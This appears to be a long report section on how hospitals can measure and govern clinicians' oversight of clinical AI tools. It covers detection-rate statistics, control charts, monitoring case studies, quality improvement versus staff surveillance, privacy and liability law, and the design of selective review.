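The log records the errors that reviewers corrected but not the ones they missed. A doctor who corrected four wrong outputs may have caught four out of four or four out of 40. To calculate her detection rate, the hospital needs to know how many of the outputs she reviewed were wrong.

One way to estimate how many errors a reviewer catches is to have a second person check the same outputs independently. Suppose a clinician reviews 200 outputs, six of them wrong, and catches four. Her estimated detection rate is 67%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 30% to 90%, so six errors are too few to show whether she is a poor reviewer or an excellent one.

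If 50 such clinicians together catch 200 of 300 errors, the estimate is still 67%, but the interval narrows to about 61% to 72%. This calculation treats the 300 errors as independent, although a careless clinician will probably miss several of the errors she is shown. If that clustering doubled the variance, the interval would widen to about 59% to 74%, which is precise enough for a hospital to judge whether its review process works.

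Ranking the 50 clinicians on the same data would be a mistake. Even if each had a true detection rate of exactly two-thirds, chance alone would lead about five to catch two or fewer of their six errors, and about four to catch all six. The hospital might retrain the first group and praise the second even though both were equally good at detecting errors.

Independent checking takes a lot of work because missed errors are rare. If the second reviewer checked a random 20 of the 196 outputs that the clinician left uncorrected, she would have a 19% chance of finding at least one of the two missed errors.

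A warning signal could direct a reviewer to the outputs most likely to be wrong. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026) describes a method that compares software for detecting brain bleeds with five other models and treats disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. The method doesn't need access to the software's internal workings, so a hospital could use it with a commercial product. But it would miss errors that all six models share. The disputed scans would also be harder than usual, so the hospital would still need a random sample of the rest to estimate the software's overall detection rate.

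A hospital that plants errors in the AI's output doesn't have to search for mistakes, because it already knows which outputs are wrong. But in live use, unlike in a research simulation, a planted error could reach a real patient. The hospital can attach the error to a fictitious patient, though staff may recognise the patient as fake. It can instead intercept the output as soon as the clinician signs it, which puts a real patient at risk if the interception fails.

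The kind of errors the hospital plants also affects the score, because an absurd statement is probably easier to catch than a missing allergy. Planting errors frequently can inflate the score by leading reviewers to expect them.

Planting errors infrequently gives too little data on individual clinicians. Suppose each clinician reviews 100 outputs a week, one of which contains a planted error. Estimating one clinician's detection rate to within ten percentage points would take about 85 planted errors, or more than a year and a half. Fifty clinicians together would encounter that many in less than two weeks.

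### Separating real change from chance

A detection or override rate will vary from week to week even if nothing important has changed. A control chart helps separate this ordinary variation from a real change. It plots the measure over time, with a line at its usual level and limits on either side, typically three standard deviations away. A point outside the limits is worth investigating.

Suppose staff on one ward receive 400 alerts a week and usually override 60%. The limits are about 53% and 67%, so a week at 72% needs an explanation but a week at 65% does not. On a ward with only 50 alerts a week, the limits are about 39% and 81%, and 72% could easily be chance. Even with these wide limits, a hospital that charted 20 wards every week would get about three false signals a year.

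A chart shows that something has changed but not why. The override rate may have jumped because of a software update, sicker patients or a new group of junior doctors. If the log includes the model version, the hospital can at least check whether a software update explains the change.

To detect small, lasting changes, hospitals can use a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which adds up successive departures from the expected level. Noori and colleagues used one at the University Hospital of Bern to monitor BEACON, a model that warns of circulatory and respiratory failure in intensive care. They tracked how its accuracy differed between men and women over successive 18-day periods. For circulatory failure, the chart briefly crossed its warning limit in early February 2026. The study included only 64 women over 114 days, or about ten per period, and the researchers thought the spike probably reflected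 these small numbers.

Fixed thresholds are simpler than control charts but take less account of sample size, so a small hospital would cross the same threshold by chance more often than a large one. Al-Horani and Tadesse (2026), in *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems*, propose a review whenever a model's AUC drops by more than 5%, with responses ranging from investigation to restoring an earlier version. They advise hospitals to adjust the thresholds to their own patients and risk tolerance.

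Breaking results down can expose problems that don't show up in averages. At Mount Sinai in New York, Noori and colleagues logged 2.9 million predictions from Epic's model of which patients would miss appointments. The model predicted that patients would miss 31.7% of evening appointments, but they missed 58.5%. These appointments made up only 0.07% of the predictions, so they barely affected the overall results.

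Groups can also differ for innocent reasons. Wards where fewer alerts are correct should have higher override rates, even if their staff judge alerts equally well. Kirchhoff and colleagues give the example of a senior specialist who overrides most alerts and a junior doctor who accepts most of them. The specialist may have better judgement, the junior may need training, or the alerts may not be specific enough.

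Splitting the data too finely brings back the problem with individual scores. Dividing the 300 errors among ten wards and three professional roles would leave an average of ten per group. A group that caught seven of its ten would have an interval of about 40% to 89%.

### Monitoring programmes in hospitals

There is little published evidence on whether monitoring works. Naveed and Pasquini (2026), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, reviewed 78 sources from all industries that presented a monitoring approach or tool. Only nine evaluated it in live use, and 45 included no formal evaluation. Most accounts of the hospital programmes below come from the people who ran them, so these accounts can show what monitoring found but not how often it misses problems.

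The Mayo Clinic monitors 17 radiology algorithms that its staff developed. Together they run more than 10,000 times a week. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes daily automatic emails about technical failures, weekly checks of usage and drift, and yearly reviews that include users' feedback. Even usage proved hard to measure. The number of runs overstates it because the software processes many scans whose results nobody uses. For four of the algorithms, Mayo also counts how often radiologists click to accept, rework or reject a result, but radiologists can use a result without clicking.

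These simple counts still uncovered faults. Weekly runs of two algorithms fell to zero after changes elsewhere in the hospital's systems stopped scans from reaching them. In one case, someone had changed a scan's description. A control chart also showed an unexpected surge in clicks on another algorithm's results, caused by one new user responding to the wrong algorithm. Such mistakes matter because a click can put a result in the patient's record.

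Some faults emerged only when staff looked at many cases together. An algorithm that outlines arteries in the head and neck kept failing, but the reports seemed unrelated. At the annual review, staff traced the failures to large images with thin slices, which often came from new scanners. The failures slowed specialists, who took a median of 44 minutes to prepare a case without the software's outline and 19 minutes with it.

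Clinicians in Bern had complained that BEACON raised too many alarms just after patients arrived, and 16.5% of logged alarms did come in the first hour. More seriously, the log showed that these early alarms were about as frequent in patients who later deteriorated as in those who stayed stable, so the hospital stopped sending them to doctors.

Nobody at the bedside had noticed that the model gave lower risk scores to patients who were about to deteriorate if their laboratory results were old. Among patients within eight hours of deteriorating, the average score was 0.18 if the last laboratory measurement was less than two hours old and 0.01 if it was more than 22 hours old. The model had partly learned to associate recent testing with doctors' concern. A doctor could therefore be reassured by a score that had fallen only because the patient needed a new blood test.

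UW Health monitored Abridge's scribe with 20 clinicians before starting its randomised trial. A dashboard tracked use, patient consent, time spent on notes and work outside clinic hours. Separately, professional coders compared the diagnoses in the notes with those listed for the visit, and found that accuracy had fallen from 79% to 35%. The drop came from a change to the note template, not from the scribe. Staff had simplified the template, which used to insert the list of diagnoses automatically. Accuracy recovered to 80% after they redesigned the template and retrained users.

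The dashboard showed only weak signs of this problem. Use of the scribe fell by 6.8 percentage points and time spent on notes rose by 0.43 hours per eight-hour day, but both confidence intervals included zero. A hospital that relied on automatic measures alone might have missed a large fall in accuracy.

The coders spent 598 hours on manual review, about 15 weeks of full-time work for one person. The team considered this unsustainable for the larger trial and built an automated checker with GPT-4o. Its compliance scores correlated closely with the coders' scores (0.97), but for the ten most common diagnoses it found an average of only 66% of the codes the coders found. The checker may be good enough to detect a general decline, but it is a poor substitute for a person checking a particular note.

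Leeds Teaching Hospitals NHS Trust's *Insights from the FAMOS deployment at Leeds* claims that a British pilot measured automation bias directly. The pilot combined a live dashboard for radiology AI with regular reviews in which radiologists compared their own readings with the software's. Clinicians at one site reportedly accepted AI outputs with too little scrutiny more often than clinicians elsewhere. The article's author runs the company that makes the dashboard, and he gives no figures and does not explain how the pilot measured the bias.

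Hospitals have little evidence to use when budgeting for monitoring. Wang and Wang found no cost estimate from one hospital that another could safely use, and Mayo's account omits the staff hours its programme takes. IHI reports that most health systems lack the staff or funding for comprehensive monitoring and rely on manual audits and periodic reviews. It recommends monitoring high-risk tools more intensively and making a clinician, a data scientist and an IT specialist jointly responsible for each tool. The 598 hours at UW Health covered a single measure in a small group of clinicians and did not include the time staff spent redesigning the template and retraining users.

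## Governing monitoring as quality improvement

An AI log that shows whether review works also shows what each clinician clicked, to the minute. Suppose a nurse dismisses a sepsis alert at 3:10 a.m. and the patient is in intensive care by morning. One hospital uses the log for quality improvement, which looks for faults in how care is delivered. It examines three months of similar alerts, finds that night staff dismiss most of them because the score lags behind the latest blood results, and changes the display. Another hospital uses the log for surveillance, which here means collecting data on identifiable staff in order to judge or discipline them. It prints out the nurse's record and calls her to a meeting with her manager.

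### Two uses of the same log

| | Quality improvement | Surveillance |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Find and fix faults in the work process | Judge or discipline individuals |
| Unit of analysis | Alert type, ward, shift or software version | Named clinician |
| Identifiability | Analysts see codes or group totals | Analysts see names |
| Access | A small team outside the line of management | Managers and the personnel department |
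| Retention | Until the team has answered its question | Indefinitely, in case the data prove useful |
| Consequences for staff | Support and training, with a separate route for misconduct | Warnings, ratings or loss of pay |
| What happens next | The hospital changes the alert, the staffing or the screen | The hospital acts against a person and leaves the system alone |

Real programmes often combine features from both columns. A hospital might remove names from its reports but let managers ask for them, or promise not to discipline anyone and then never fix the alert. The feature in the last row is the hardest to fake, because staff can see whether anything changed.

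Xu and colleagues warn that extensive monitoring risks surveillance, lost privacy, extra work and defensive practice. These risks grow as records become more detailed. *Using ambient AI in clinical consultations* proposes auditing the transcripts that AI scribes produce, because they preserve reasoning that a doctor speaks aloud but leaves out of the note. The paper makes just and transparent governance a condition of these audits. A hospital could use 500 transcripts to study how its doctors explain uncertainty to patients, but a manager could also search them for one doctor's careless remark.

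### When improvement becomes research

In the United States, an ethics board must generally review research on people or confirm that it is exempt. The federal regulation, the Common Rule, defines research as a systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to generalisable knowledge. It covers studies that federal agencies conduct or fund, and many hospitals apply it more widely.

A ward team that wants to know why its own overrides rose is not doing research in this sense. A hospital is probably doing research if it randomly assigns 20 wards to two alert designs to tell other hospitals which is safer. The clinicians whose clicks it analyses may then be research subjects, along with the patients. According to guidance from the federal Office for Human Research Protections, an intention to publish does not by itself determine whether a project is research.

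Experienced institutions have misjudged the boundary between research and quality improvement. In 2007 the office found that Johns Hopkins University had wrongly exempted a study from full ethics review. The study examined a checklist for preventing bloodstream infections in Michigan's intensive care units. The following year the office explained that hospitals could keep using the checklist without such review because they were now only putting a practice in place to improve care.

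A hospital can settle both questions at the start. *Operating Room Black Box (ORBB)* (Nippak, Ross and colleagues, 2025) describes a Canadian hospital's survey of its nurses about recording equipment in operating rooms. The hospital used a self-assessment tool to confirm that the project was quality improvement, and its research ethics board separately approved the use of the data for publication.

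### What privilege protects

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 lets American hospitals analyse errors without creating new evidence for lawsuits. A hospital can prepare an analysis for a patient safety organisation, a federally listed body that collects and studies such reports. Once the hospital has reported the analysis, it is privileged, so a patient's lawyer cannot normally obtain it or use it in court. The exceptions are narrow. For instance, it can be disclosed in a criminal case only after a judge has examined it in private and found that it contains evidence of a crime, matters to the case and is not reasonably available elsewhere. The Act also bars employers from punishing staff who report in good faith.

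The privilege does not cover the medical record, other original records, or information that the hospital keeps separately from its safety system. The other side in a lawsuit can therefore usually still obtain an audit log that the hospital already keeps for security and clinical purposes. In the sepsis example, the team's conclusion that the score lagged behind the blood results could be privileged, but the record of the nurse's click at 3:10 probably would not be. Sending a copy of the log to a patient safety organisation would not change that.

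State laws add a peer-review privilege for committees in which clinicians assess one another's work. Its scope varies by state, and federal courts have mostly declined to apply it to claims under federal law. A hospital can therefore promise staff how it will use the log itself, but it can't guarantee that nobody else will use it against them.

### European rules on staff data

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a log of named clinicians' actions is personal data about the clinicians as well as the patients. The hospital must specify the log's purpose, collect only the data that purpose requires, and not reuse the data for an incompatible purpose. It must delete or anonymize the data once the purpose no longer requires identifiable records. Replacing names with codes reduces the risk to staff, but the regulation still applies while the hospital holds the key. Systematic monitoring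 of employees often also requires a written risk assessment before it begins.

Asking staff for consent is a limited safeguard. In a French survey of 699 operating-room professionals, more than 95% wanted a formal consent process for recording (Slosse, Allemang--Trivalle and colleagues, 2026, *Implementation of audiovisual recording in the operating room*). But European data-protection authorities consider employees' consent rarely freely given, because refusing an employer can have consequences. A nurse in Nippak's survey feared this, writing that staff who did not agree would be "barred from working" in the operating room.

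Article 26(7) of the EU AI Act also requires an employer to tell workers' representatives and the affected workers before it uses a high-risk AI system on them at work. The Act does not require their agreement, although national law may. German works councils, for example, have a right of co-determination over technical equipment that monitors employees' behaviour or performance.

Annex III of the Act also classes AI intended to monitor and evaluate people's performance and behaviour at work as high-risk. An analyst who counts overrides in a spreadsheet is probably not using AI, but a hospital that buys a machine-learning product to score each clinician on her overrides has a second high-risk system in addition to the clinical one. Annex III's exemption for systems that pose little risk does not cover those that profile individuals. The duties for staff-scoring software start in December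 2027, along with those for other Annex III systems.

Since February 2025, employers have been banned from using AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. An AI scribe that rated doctors' moods from their voices for their managers would probably be illegal.

### Cameras at the sink

Hospitals have used electronic monitoring longest for hand hygiene. *Using high-technology to enforce low-technology safety measures* (2012) reports on a 17-bed intensive care unit where researchers installed cameras with a view of every sink and sanitiser dispenser. Door sensors detected people entering and leaving, and remote auditors checked whether they cleaned their hands. For the first 16 weeks staff received no feedback, and compliance was below 10%. UPI (2012) reports that hallway boards then began to show compliance rates, with messages such as "Great Shift!!", and that supervisors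 received summaries by email. Compliance rose to 82% and then held at 88% over a further 75 weeks.

The improvement came with the feedback, not the cameras, and the boards showed aggregate rates without naming individuals, which supports group-level reporting. But the study covered one unit and had no control group. The review *Evolution of the digital operating room* notes that longer studies of infection rates are still needed to justify such systems.

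Audits can overstate how well staff normally behave. *Evaluation of Barriers to Audit-and-Feedback Programs That Used Direct Observation* cites earlier studies in which compliance was substantially higher when auditors were present. In the programmes it examined, auditors struggled to observe staff unnoticed, and doubts about the accuracy of their results hindered effective feedback.

Hidden cameras are one way around the problem. *The long-term impact of immediate verbal feedback of hand hygiene compliance* used them in a 16-bed Israeli intensive care unit to measure compliance throughout 2017 and again from July 2019 to June 2020. Between those periods, an infection control nurse openly observed staff and gave them immediate verbal feedback. But a hospital that secretly filmed its staff to check how they used AI would struggle to convince them that it was looking for faults in the system.

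Individual feedback need not go to a manager. *Evaluating automatic hand hygiene monitoring systems* describes a study on three wards in which badges sensed alcohol on the wearer's hands and turned from green to amber to red if the wearer did not clean them. Compliance tripled to 66.5% and stayed up when the researchers switched the colours off. It fell in a later phase, when staff received only tables and graphs after the event. The badge alerted wearers while they could still clean their hands, although colleagues and patients could presumably see the colour too.

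Automated monitoring is often too inaccurate to judge individuals. *Artificial intelligence for monitoring hand hygiene compliance in healthcare settings* (Lin, Lv and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies, most of them small technical tests. Camera systems built for a particular intensive care unit reached 95% accuracy, but models meant to work across settings reached only 56%, so a nurse judged 100 times by one of these models could expect about 44 errors.

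Serious AI errors are too rare for individual clinicians' detection rates to be reliable, even when the log is perfect. Hand hygiene monitoring produces far more data. In one burn centre, 41 workers had 20,095 opportunities to clean their hands, about 490 each, and did so 76% of the time.

### Recording the operating room

Operating-room recorders more closely resemble the monitoring of AI use because they capture judgement and teamwork. The best-known is the OR Black Box, which combines video, sound and data from medical devices. The American Hospital Association's *How OR 'Black Boxes' Are Helping to Improve Safety* reports that Stanford Medicine and about two dozen other hospitals in North America and Western Europe use it.

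*Remote video auditing with real-time feedback in an academic surgical suite* (2017), a summary on PSNet, AHRQ's patient-safety site, describes a study of simpler video auditing for the surgical safety checklist. All the operating rooms had cameras, and researchers randomly assigned some to receive real-time feedback as well. Checklist use improved sharply in both groups, but more in the rooms with feedback. Once every room had feedback, teams passed up to 91% of checks before anaesthesia, 95% before the first incision and 84% at the end. Turnover between scheduled operations also became faster. Compliance may have risen in the rooms without feedback because staff were being watched, or because they carried habits from one room to another. The summary gives no results for patients' health.

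The evidence for full recorders is weaker. *Enhancing Surgical Safety and Efficiency*, a 2025 review by Siegel, Rotärmel and colleagues, found 17 clinical studies, all of the OR Black Box. Most were preliminary, with small samples, short study periods and staff who might have behaved differently because they knew they were being recorded. Slosse and colleagues cite one study in which technical errors and communication failures fell significantly after a year of use.

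Some of this research also comes from people with ties to the manufacturer. *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (Møller, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025) compared checklist use seen on video with checklist use documented in the medical record. Teodor Grantcharov, a co-author, founded the company that makes the recorder.

### What staff and patients think of it

In a survey of French operating-room staff by Slosse and colleagues, about 81% expected recording to help education and training, but 82% feared that hospitals would use it for surveillance and control by superiors, and 77% feared that someone would use the data against them. Among surgical staff, 54% felt mistrustful about working in a recorded room, as did 63% of anaesthesia staff. Few respondents had worked with a recorder, so these are mostly expectations. Only 22% to 36% of those who opened the questionnaire completed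 it, so people with strong views may be overrepresented.

Opinions of recording vary with the setting. In Nippak's survey of 50 Ontario nurses, 58% thought recording could improve safety culture and 28% disagreed. They were almost evenly split on whether it would help the team communicate (40% against 42%), and one feared it would be "seen as a way to punish team members". *Implementation of the Operating Room Black Box Research Program* reports that patients and administrators at the Ottawa Hospital liked the idea, while clinicians' reactions ranged from enthusiasm to feeling threatened. Danish staff were on average neutral or positive and worried little about data safety, according to *Enhancing surgical performance in cardiothoracic surgery with innovations from computer vision*.

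These surveys measure attitudes, and none compared a punitive programme with a protected one. That confidentiality makes staff accept monitoring is therefore plausible but unproven. Recording might also do some harm. The review *Ethics in the operating room* notes that being watched could improve a surgeon's behaviour but could also add stress and worsen her performance.

### Flight data and the gatekeeper

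Hospitals could borrow the approach of airlines' flight-data programmes, which analyse ordinary flights rather than accidents. Software scans the data for events such as a landing approach that was too fast or steep, and analysts look for patterns without knowing who was flying. If they need the crew's account, a gatekeeper, often a pilot from the union, looks up the names and speaks to the crew in confidence.

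In the United States these programmes are voluntary. Under its own regulations, the Federal Aviation Administration cannot use data from an approved programme in enforcement action against the airline or its staff, except for criminal or deliberate acts. European rules require monitoring on larger airliners, and the monitoring must be non-punitive and protect the source of the data.

Both are based on just culture, a policy that separates honest error from recklessness. EU aviation law defines it as not punishing front-line staff for actions in keeping with their training and experience, but not tolerating gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. A common test is whether a colleague with similar training would probably have done the same in that situation. In *Flight rules for clinical AI*, Ong, Merle and colleagues trace healthcare's version of just culture to aviation.

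Ong and colleagues report that the death rate among airline passengers has halved every decade, but flight-data programmes don't account for all of the decline, because aircraft, training and air traffic control also improved. The model also fits hospitals imperfectly. Ong and colleagues note that aviation has well-funded central bodies to support its safety culture, while healthcare's can be fragmented. Analysts can check an approach speed against a fixed limit, but whether an override was wrong depends on the patient. Removing names also hides less on a small ward. If only two nurses worked on Tuesday night, anyone who saw the rota can identify them from a report on that night's overrides.

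### A charter for the log

A hospital can turn these precedents into a short written agreement with its staff. One version might read:

1. The hospital will use the monitoring log to find and fix faults in how staff and AI tools work together. Any other use needs a new agreement.
2. The log will record the output, the software version, the response, the time and the patient's outcome. It will not record keystrokes, location or sound.
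3. Reports will cover groups of at least ten clinicians. Two gatekeepers, one of them chosen by staff, will hold the key that links codes to names.
4. Managers may not see individual records or use them in appraisals, pay, promotion or rostering.
5. If a gatekeeper finds signs of recklessness, intentional harm or immediate danger to patients, she will refer the case to a professional standards panel. The panel will gather its own evidence and hear the clinician.
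6. Staff representatives will help run the programme and can see every search that anyone makes in the log.
7. The hospital will delete the key after six months and the coded data after two years, unless the law or an open case requires it to keep them.
8. Every three months the hospital will publish what it found, what it changed and what it decided to leave alone.

The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has tested this charter. The six months in the seventh clause match the minimum time that Article 26(6) of the AI Act will require deployers to keep a high-risk system's logs. The charter covers only the copy used for monitoring. The medical record, including its signatures, has its own retention rules. A hospital that expects a lawsuit may have to keep all relevant data.

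Publishing fixes reassures staff and obliges the hospital to act on what it learns. It also lets staff correct a wrong explanation before it becomes policy.

### A sudden rise in overrides

Suppose staff on the ward with 400 alerts a week, who usually override 60% of them, override 288 (72%) one week. That is above the control chart's upper limit of 67%, so someone has to find out why.

The analyst first checks that the log is complete and that the software version has not changed. She then splits the alerts by type of patient, without using names. Of the 400 alerts, 120 were for patients recovering from surgery, and staff overrode 108 of them (90%). They overrode 180 of the other 280 (64%), which is within the ordinary range. The ward had begun taking surgical patients that week because another ward had closed for repairs. A manager who ranked nurses by override rate would have rated those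 caring for the surgical patients "worst".

The analyst still doesn't know whether the overrides were right. A doctor and a nurse from elsewhere in the hospital review the 108 charts with the clinicians' names hidden. They judge that 105 of the overrides were right, because pain and recent surgery explained the fast heart rates behind the alerts. The other three patients had early infections.

Two of those three alerts looked just like the false ones. The third was among 15 that a single user dismissed within a minute at 4:00. A gatekeeper looks up the user and phones her. The nurse explains that she was covering two wards because a colleague was ill, and that the alerts were blocking the screen she needed to give an urgent drug. Most nurses would have done the same, so the gatekeeper records a staffing problem and a screen problem and does not share the nurse's name.

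The gatekeeper would instead refer her to the panel if she had had time to check, had dismissed alerts unread before, and had kept doing so after colleagues warned her that a patient had come to harm.

The hospital tells the three patients about the missed infections. It moves the alerts so they no longer cover the drug screen, arranges night cover and tests a different threshold for patients who have just had surgery. It judges the changes by how quickly staff treat infections in these patients, and does not set a target for the override rate.

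### Where the conflict remains

Staff may suspect that "quality improvement" is only a kinder name for surveillance, and a charter alone can't prove otherwise. A record of every search that staff representatives are free to read is better evidence. Even so, many people remain unconvinced by safeguards. In the French survey, 53% of surgical staff but only 38% of anaesthesia staff thought that measures taken in advance could prevent the risks of recording.

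Insurers, a new chief executive or the other side in an employment dispute may also later want to use data that a hospital collected to fix alerts. Slosse and colleagues note that insurers have begun to introduce operating-room recording in the hope of reducing litigation. The strongest protection is to delete the key that links coded entries to clinicians, so that nobody can misuse it. But deletion limits what the hospital can learn when a diagnosis arrives late. If a cancer appears a year after a radiologist dismissed an AI mark, the hospital can still connect the diagnosis to the coded entry and learn about the software, but the gatekeeper can no longer ask the radiologist what she saw.

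Patients have a stronger complaint, because confidentiality can hide harm from the people who suffered it. Many of them want recordings to be used as legal evidence, which is what staff fear. Among French patients who had had complications from surgery or anaesthesia, 70% supported this use, compared with 47% of those who had not. In 2004 Florida's voters amended the state constitution to give patients access to records of adverse medical incidents. In 2017 the state's Supreme Court rejected a hospital's argument that the federal safety privilege overrode this right for the records in that case.

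A hospital can meet part of this objection by protecting the analysis and the names while telling the patient what happened. Since 2014, a statutory duty of candour has required healthcare organisations in England to be open with patients about serious safety incidents. Openness may also threaten staff less than they expect, since *Enhancing surgical performance in cardiothoracic surgery with innovations from computer vision* reports that video more often supports clinicians in legal disputes than harms them. But patients still wouldn't see the analysis, which may be the only place they could learn whether the hospital had ignored earlier warnings.

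Group-level reports can also protect an unsafe clinician. Ong and colleagues want hospitals to monitor how often each clinician agrees with the software and to test clinicians regularly without AI, as Britain's diabetic eye-screening programme does with its image graders. A regular test that everyone knows about and takes under the same conditions is compatible with the charter, but secretly calculating the same score from the log is not.

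The hardest cases are those with worrying but weak evidence. Suppose a gatekeeper sees that one clinician missed at least five of six known errors. If all 50 clinicians in the hospital had a two-thirds chance of catching each error, about one of them would still do this badly by chance. The log can't show whether the clinician was unlucky or is a danger to patients. The gatekeeper can offer her a confidential set of test cases. If she refuses, the hospital must either leave her alone, at some risk to patients, or break the confidentiality that persuaded her colleagues to accept the log.

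## Designing oversight to fit clinical work

When monitoring shows that clinicians are missing errors, telling them to be more careful is the easiest response but probably the least effective. The physicians in Pakistan who did worse with flawed AI advice had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI. A hospital may gain more by changing what it asks reviewers to do.

### Changing the check

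| Change | Failure it addresses | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Match review to the harm an error could do and how easily staff could undo it | Trivial and dangerous outputs get the same few seconds | A doctor approves a dose change in advance, while a clerk checks some appointment letters afterwards |
| Show the evidence needed to check an output | Reviewers judge whether the text sounds right | Clicking a sentence in a scribe's note plays that part of the consultation |
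| Make rejecting as easy as accepting | Clinicians who are unsure accept to save effort | Each takes one click |
| Give reviewers protected time | Clinicians skim outputs between patients | A radiologist has no other duties during a review session |
| Let people stop a failing tool | Staff work around a fault that everyone knows about | A charge nurse can switch off a sepsis alert at night |
| Remove checks that find nothing | Useless checks take time from useful ones | Doctors no longer confirm a risk score for patients who are going home |

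A hospital can choose when a check happens as well as whether it happens. A phone call can fix a wrong appointment date, so staff can check a sample of appointment letters after they go out. A wrong insulin dose can harm a patient within hours, so someone should check the dose before the patient receives it. Renewing a drug that a patient has taken safely for years falls in between, so a check within a day or two may be enough.

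Showing doctors the evidence behind a note helps them most in catching false statements. If a note says that a patient has stopped smoking, the doctor can click on the sentence and hear what the patient said. If the note omits an allergy, there is no sentence to click on, so the software would also have to list facts from the conversation that the note leaves out. Automated checks for omissions still miss most of them.

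If accepting a recommendation takes two seconds and rejecting it takes 30 because the doctor has to type a reason, a doctor who is unsure has an incentive to accept it just to save time. Hospitals want these reasons because they can expose faults in the tool. They could instead ask for a reason after a random tenth of all decisions, including acceptances, which would even out the effort and also show why doctors agree with the tool.

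Staff can stop a tool safely only if they have a backup. A nurse who notices that a sepsis model is using last week's blood results should be able to switch it off without waiting for a committee. Her ward then needs another way to screen for sepsis, and the hospital must already have decided who may turn the model back on.

Removing a check because it finds no errors can be risky. If doctors signed 2,000 discharge letters and changed none, the software may have made no errors, or the doctors may not have read the letters. Before dropping the check, the hospital could have another reviewer examine 300 of the letters closely. If the reviewer found no errors, the error rate would probably be below 1%, which may be low enough for discharge letters but too high for drug doses.

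Each of these changes addresses a failure that researchers have observed, but they are not a tested package.

### What it is like to check everything

Protected time won't help much if the work is so dull that reviewers stop paying attention. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* with 12 experts in psychology and computer science. The experts worked in four groups of three, and each group met twice for two hours. They had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 student answers, which left less than 15 seconds per answer for anyone who checked them all.

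Many participants who oversaw an AI's test grading tried to check everything, and found it ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the kinds of answer that the AI tended to grade too generously, or to concentrate on borderline grades. Some picked tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade. Choosing cases for their ease would be dangerous in a hospital, because the hardest cases would get the least attention.

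The groups then discussed what they needed and designed their ideal screens on paper. They wanted to understand their responsibilities, see how the AI reached its decisions, contribute something meaningful, and exchange views with colleagues and the AI. Faas and colleagues combined these needs with SMART, a psychological model in which good work is stimulating, builds mastery, allows autonomy, connects people and makes tolerable demands. From this they drew up 12 considerations for designing oversight screens.

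Faas and colleagues expect their advice to apply to medicine, but none of the participants oversaw clinical work. The workshops produced paper designs, so they cannot show whether a screen built this way would help reviewers catch more errors. Faas and colleagues' most useful contribution is to treat motivation as part of the design problem. The four conditions for meaningful oversight cover knowledge, time, authority and the means to intervene, but a reviewer who has all four could still be too bored to check the AI's output.

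### Selective review, step by step

Reviewers can spend longer on each output if they review fewer of them. Selective review tries to choose the ones most likely to be wrong:

1. The software scores each output for uncertainty or missing evidence.
2. The hospital tests the scores on past cases with known answers and sets a cut-off.
3. Outputs on the risky side of the cut-off go to a clinician, along with the evidence she needs.
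4. The rest take effect without review, except for a random sample that a clinician checks just as carefully.
5. If the sample contains too many errors, the hospital moves the cut-off or goes back to reviewing everything.

In a hypothetical example, a tool produces 1,000 outputs, of which 30 are wrong. The hospital can have clinicians briefly review all 1,000 or carefully review the 300 that the software flags.

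| | Review everything | Review flagged outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs reviewed | 1,000 | 300 |
| Time per output | 25 seconds | 80 seconds |
| Total time | 6.9 hours | 6.7 hours |
| Errors among the reviewed outputs | 30 | 24 |
| Detection rate | 50% | 80% |
| Errors caught | 15 | About 19 |
| Errors that reach patients | 15 | About 11 |

Selective review catches more errors in slightly less time, but only because the flags include 24 of the 30 errors. Reviewers who detect 80% of the errors they see need 18.75 errors among the flagged outputs to catch 15 (15 ÷ 0.8), so selective review catches more only if the flags include over 62.5% of all errors. Flagging 300 outputs at random would include about nine errors, or 30%, so the score has to find more than twice as many errors as chance would.

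The example also assumes that the extra 55 seconds raise detection from 50% to 80%. If detection rose only to 60%, the flagged outputs would have to include more than 25 of the 30 errors for selective review to catch more errors than reviewing everything. Checking the random sample, 5% of the other 700 outputs, for 80 seconds each would add 47 minutes and make selective review slightly slower than reviewing everything.

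Selective review can also catch more errors in total but fewer of the dangerous ones. Suppose three of the 30 errors could kill a patient and the flags include only one of them. Selective review would catch an average of 0.8 of these three errors, while full review would catch 1.5. A hospital should therefore calculate the break-even point separately for serious errors, or send the most dangerous kinds of output to a clinician whatever their score.

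### Testing a score for missing evidence

In *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026), Qiu, Sun and colleagues tested selective review on 1,605 past or benchmark cases. In most of them, an AI agent questioned a simulated patient, ordered tests and submitted a diagnosis. The agent used a language model small enough to run on a hospital's own computer, which keeps patient data on site. One of the two lead authors works for Mindray, a medical equipment maker.

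To score a case, the researchers gave the same model the evidence the agent had collected, without its diagnosis or reasoning, because a persuasive explanation could inflate the score. The model then rated, on a five-level scale, whether the evidence was enough to support a diagnosis. The software read the probability the model assigned to each level rather than a written answer, corrected for any level the model favoured even when the input was blank, and averaged the results into a score from 0 to 1.

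The hospital then sets a cut-off that would accept the highest-scoring half of its test cases. It accepts diagnoses automatically only if the lower confidence limit on their accuracy is at least 95%. If the scores fail that test, the agent repeats each consultation five times and the software looks for a diagnosis that the runs agree on. If that also fails, clinicians review every case.

The table shows the results when the software accepted the top-scoring half after a single run. The last column is calculated from the study's case counts.

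| Cases | Right among all diagnoses | Right among the accepted half | Share of errors sent to clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven common acute conditions | 84.0% | 98.9% | 97% |
| Acute abdominal pain | 81.5% | 96.7% | 91% |
| Nine specialty groups | 48.2% | 55.5% | 57% |
| Liver cancer, full records | 92.3% | 98.9% | 93% |
| Liver cancer, no imaging reports | 79.0% | 84.6% | 63% |

The score worked well for common acute conditions, where only three of the 88 wrong diagnoses went unreviewed. Across the specialties it did little better than sending a random half of the cases to clinicians, which would have caught about 50% of the errors. A stronger diagnostic model raised accuracy in the accepted half to 86.1%, which was still far too low. The safeguard worked here because the hospital would have sent every case to clinicians.

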